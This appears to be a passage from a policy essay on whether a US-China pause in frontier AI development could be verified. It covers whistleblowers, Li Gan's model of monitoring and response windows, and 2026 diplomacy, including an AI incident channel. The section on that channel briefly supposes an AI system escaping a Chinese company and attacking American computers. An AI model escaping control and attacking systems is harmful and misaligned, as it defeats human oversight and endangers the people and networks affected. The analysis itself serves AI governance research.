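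The same power would help the party hide a deliberate violation. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and keep its secrets, so a company ordered to run a secret project could hardly refuse or complain in public. Party control therefore makes China's conduct depend more on its leaders' intentions, because they could restrain companies well if they wanted to comply, but companies would be unlikely to stop them from cheating.

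### Whether insiders could report a breach

An engineer who discovered that a Chinese company was breaking the treaty's rules without the government's permission might safely tell the authorities, who would want to know. Telling foreign inspectors that the government itself was cheating would be far more dangerous. The Russian authorities arrested Vil Mirzayanov after he helped expose the Novichok programme, even though Russia was freer in 1992 than it is now. Most insiders who revealed secret programmes left the country first. Vladimir Pasechnik reached Britain 14 years after the biological weapons ban took effect, and a warning that took so long would come far too late to stop an AI training run.

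A treaty could give inspectors the right to interview employees in private or abroad. In 2002 the Security Council allowed inspectors to take Iraqi scientists and their families out of the country for interviews, but the inspectors apparently never did. A scientist who accepts such an offer may leave parents and colleagues behind, and the government can guess who talked. Interviewing many employees at random would make an informant harder to identify.

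Insiders can speak more freely in the United States than in China. Wagman mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned about the race towards self-improving AI. American employees can still be sued, or prosecuted if they reveal classified work, but China would probably learn more from them than the United States would learn from Chinese employees.

### How long a pause could last

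In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how the growth of computing power affects a pause in frontier AI development. The forecasting group AI Futures Project, for example, has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years. Gan asks how long two rivals could deter each other from advancing in secret.

In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other. Both stop developing stronger models but continue safety research and keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it, and the time it has to do this is the response window.

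If the follower started a secret programme when the pause began, it would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. It would take this long because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from learning from the leader, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes. But the stock of computing power doubles every six months, and Gan assumes that quadrupling it doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that started a year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would need only 5.7. The time available to respond therefore halves over two years, even though the visible gap between the two countries stays the same.

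Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and escapes detection, and 1 if both race. Suppose that inspectors would expose a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and that the window is w months. They then catch a violator in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw), and the two countries go back to racing. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

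m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1) ÷ (2.5 − 1)] ≈ 0.383

With a 12-month window, inspectors need a monthly detection chance (m) of about 0.032 to deter a calculating government. That gives them only a 32% chance of catching a violation in time, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

As the window shrinks, m has to rise, and monitoring costs money. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, and at the cost Gan assumes, this would pay for a rate of at most 0.0556 a month. The window must therefore be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months. It falls below that after 18.9 months of the pause, when enough monitoring to deter cheating starts to cost more than the agreement is worth. Other assumptions give different dates:

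| Assumption | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| **Main example** | 18.9 |
| **Leader needs two months to restart** | 10.9 |
| **Computing power doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Never holds |
| **Follower must match the leader's safety research** | 25.5 |
| **Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive** | 12.4 |
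| **Follower six months behind but with equal computing power** | Never holds |

(The model's range ends at month 31.8, when the three-year pause in the example is too close to its end for the follower to catch up.)

The last row matters for the United States and China, because a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring such a follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Such an agreement could at least start if the cost were half of what is assumed. Matching safety research also helps, because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries.

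Gan also finds that a very dangerous race can weaken an agreement. If racing from the start carried an 80% chance of catastrophe, a leading country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would therefore not be credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter the rival. Safety research during the pause would make the threat credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement could then hold only until month 10.4. Fred Iklé asked what a country should do after it detects a violation, and that is harder to answer when the obvious response, joining the race, might destroy both countries.

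Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The model assumes that findings are always true and public, and it omits the risk that inspectors will learn military secrets. It also treats the growth of computing power as fixed. In the model, a treaty that also froze the number of chips would stop the window from shrinking, though better algorithms could still shrink it in practice.

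The model does not depend on either country's type of government. Secrecy would raise the monitoring cost, because finding a violation in a closed country takes more work. If secrecy doubled that cost, no agreement could start under Gan's assumptions. More openness in China would therefore make an agreement last longer, even if its leaders' intentions did not change.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they are not known to be negotiating limits on it. They agreed to pursue a dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but made little progress over the summer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported talks shortly before Xi visited Washington in September. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan 2026) reported that Xi offered during the visit to continue the dialogue and work with the United States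 to prevent the misuse of AI.

Trump and Xi agreed at the Washington summit to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. But he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it led China by at least a year and he did not want to open its AI work to China.

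On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced a separate round of talks that month.

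In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Trump said they had agreed that AI guardrails were good, according to Reuters. But Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, a position that Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes as clearly different from Xi's.

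The most specific understanding concerns weapons. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Without a text, it is unclear what would count as a major operation or how much a person would have to decide.

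A channel for reporting AI incidents could still be useful. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese company and attacked American computers, a quick explanation from the Chinese government might prevent the United States from treating it as a state attack. A record of honest warnings might also make later promises more believable. But the channel relies on each government to report its own accidents and gives neither a right to inspect anything.

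### The same doubts in Beijing

China has its own reasons to doubt an American promise. The United States left the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and a nuclear deal that Iran was keeping. A five-year pause would include at least one presidential election. A new president could cancel an agreement made without the Senate, and the Senate might not approve a treaty. After Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026, Wu told the Global Times that the result had not changed Trump's basic approach to China, but Trump's term ends in January 2029.

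Beijing also sees American calls for restraint as a way to keep China behind. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for cooperation with China to slow AI development while continuing to limit its access to advanced chips. The Global Times called his proposals a "Cold War playbook". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. To a Chinese official, the United States could appear to be discussing safety while trying to increase its lead, which is the kind of bad faith that Dodge and Hochberg expect from China.

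A social media account linked to Chinese state media argued in September that serious talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules bound its own AI companies. This condition may be an excuse for delay, but China would take a real risk if it restrained its companies while American companies had only made promises.

China could probably detect American cheating more easily than the United States could detect Chinese cheating, because American journalists, employees and members of Congress can speak more freely. China may worry more that the United States would legally withdraw after China had opened its data centres and slowed its own companies. Three months' notice, as in the NPT, would give China little protection, because the United States could finish a large training run about 100 days after leaving.
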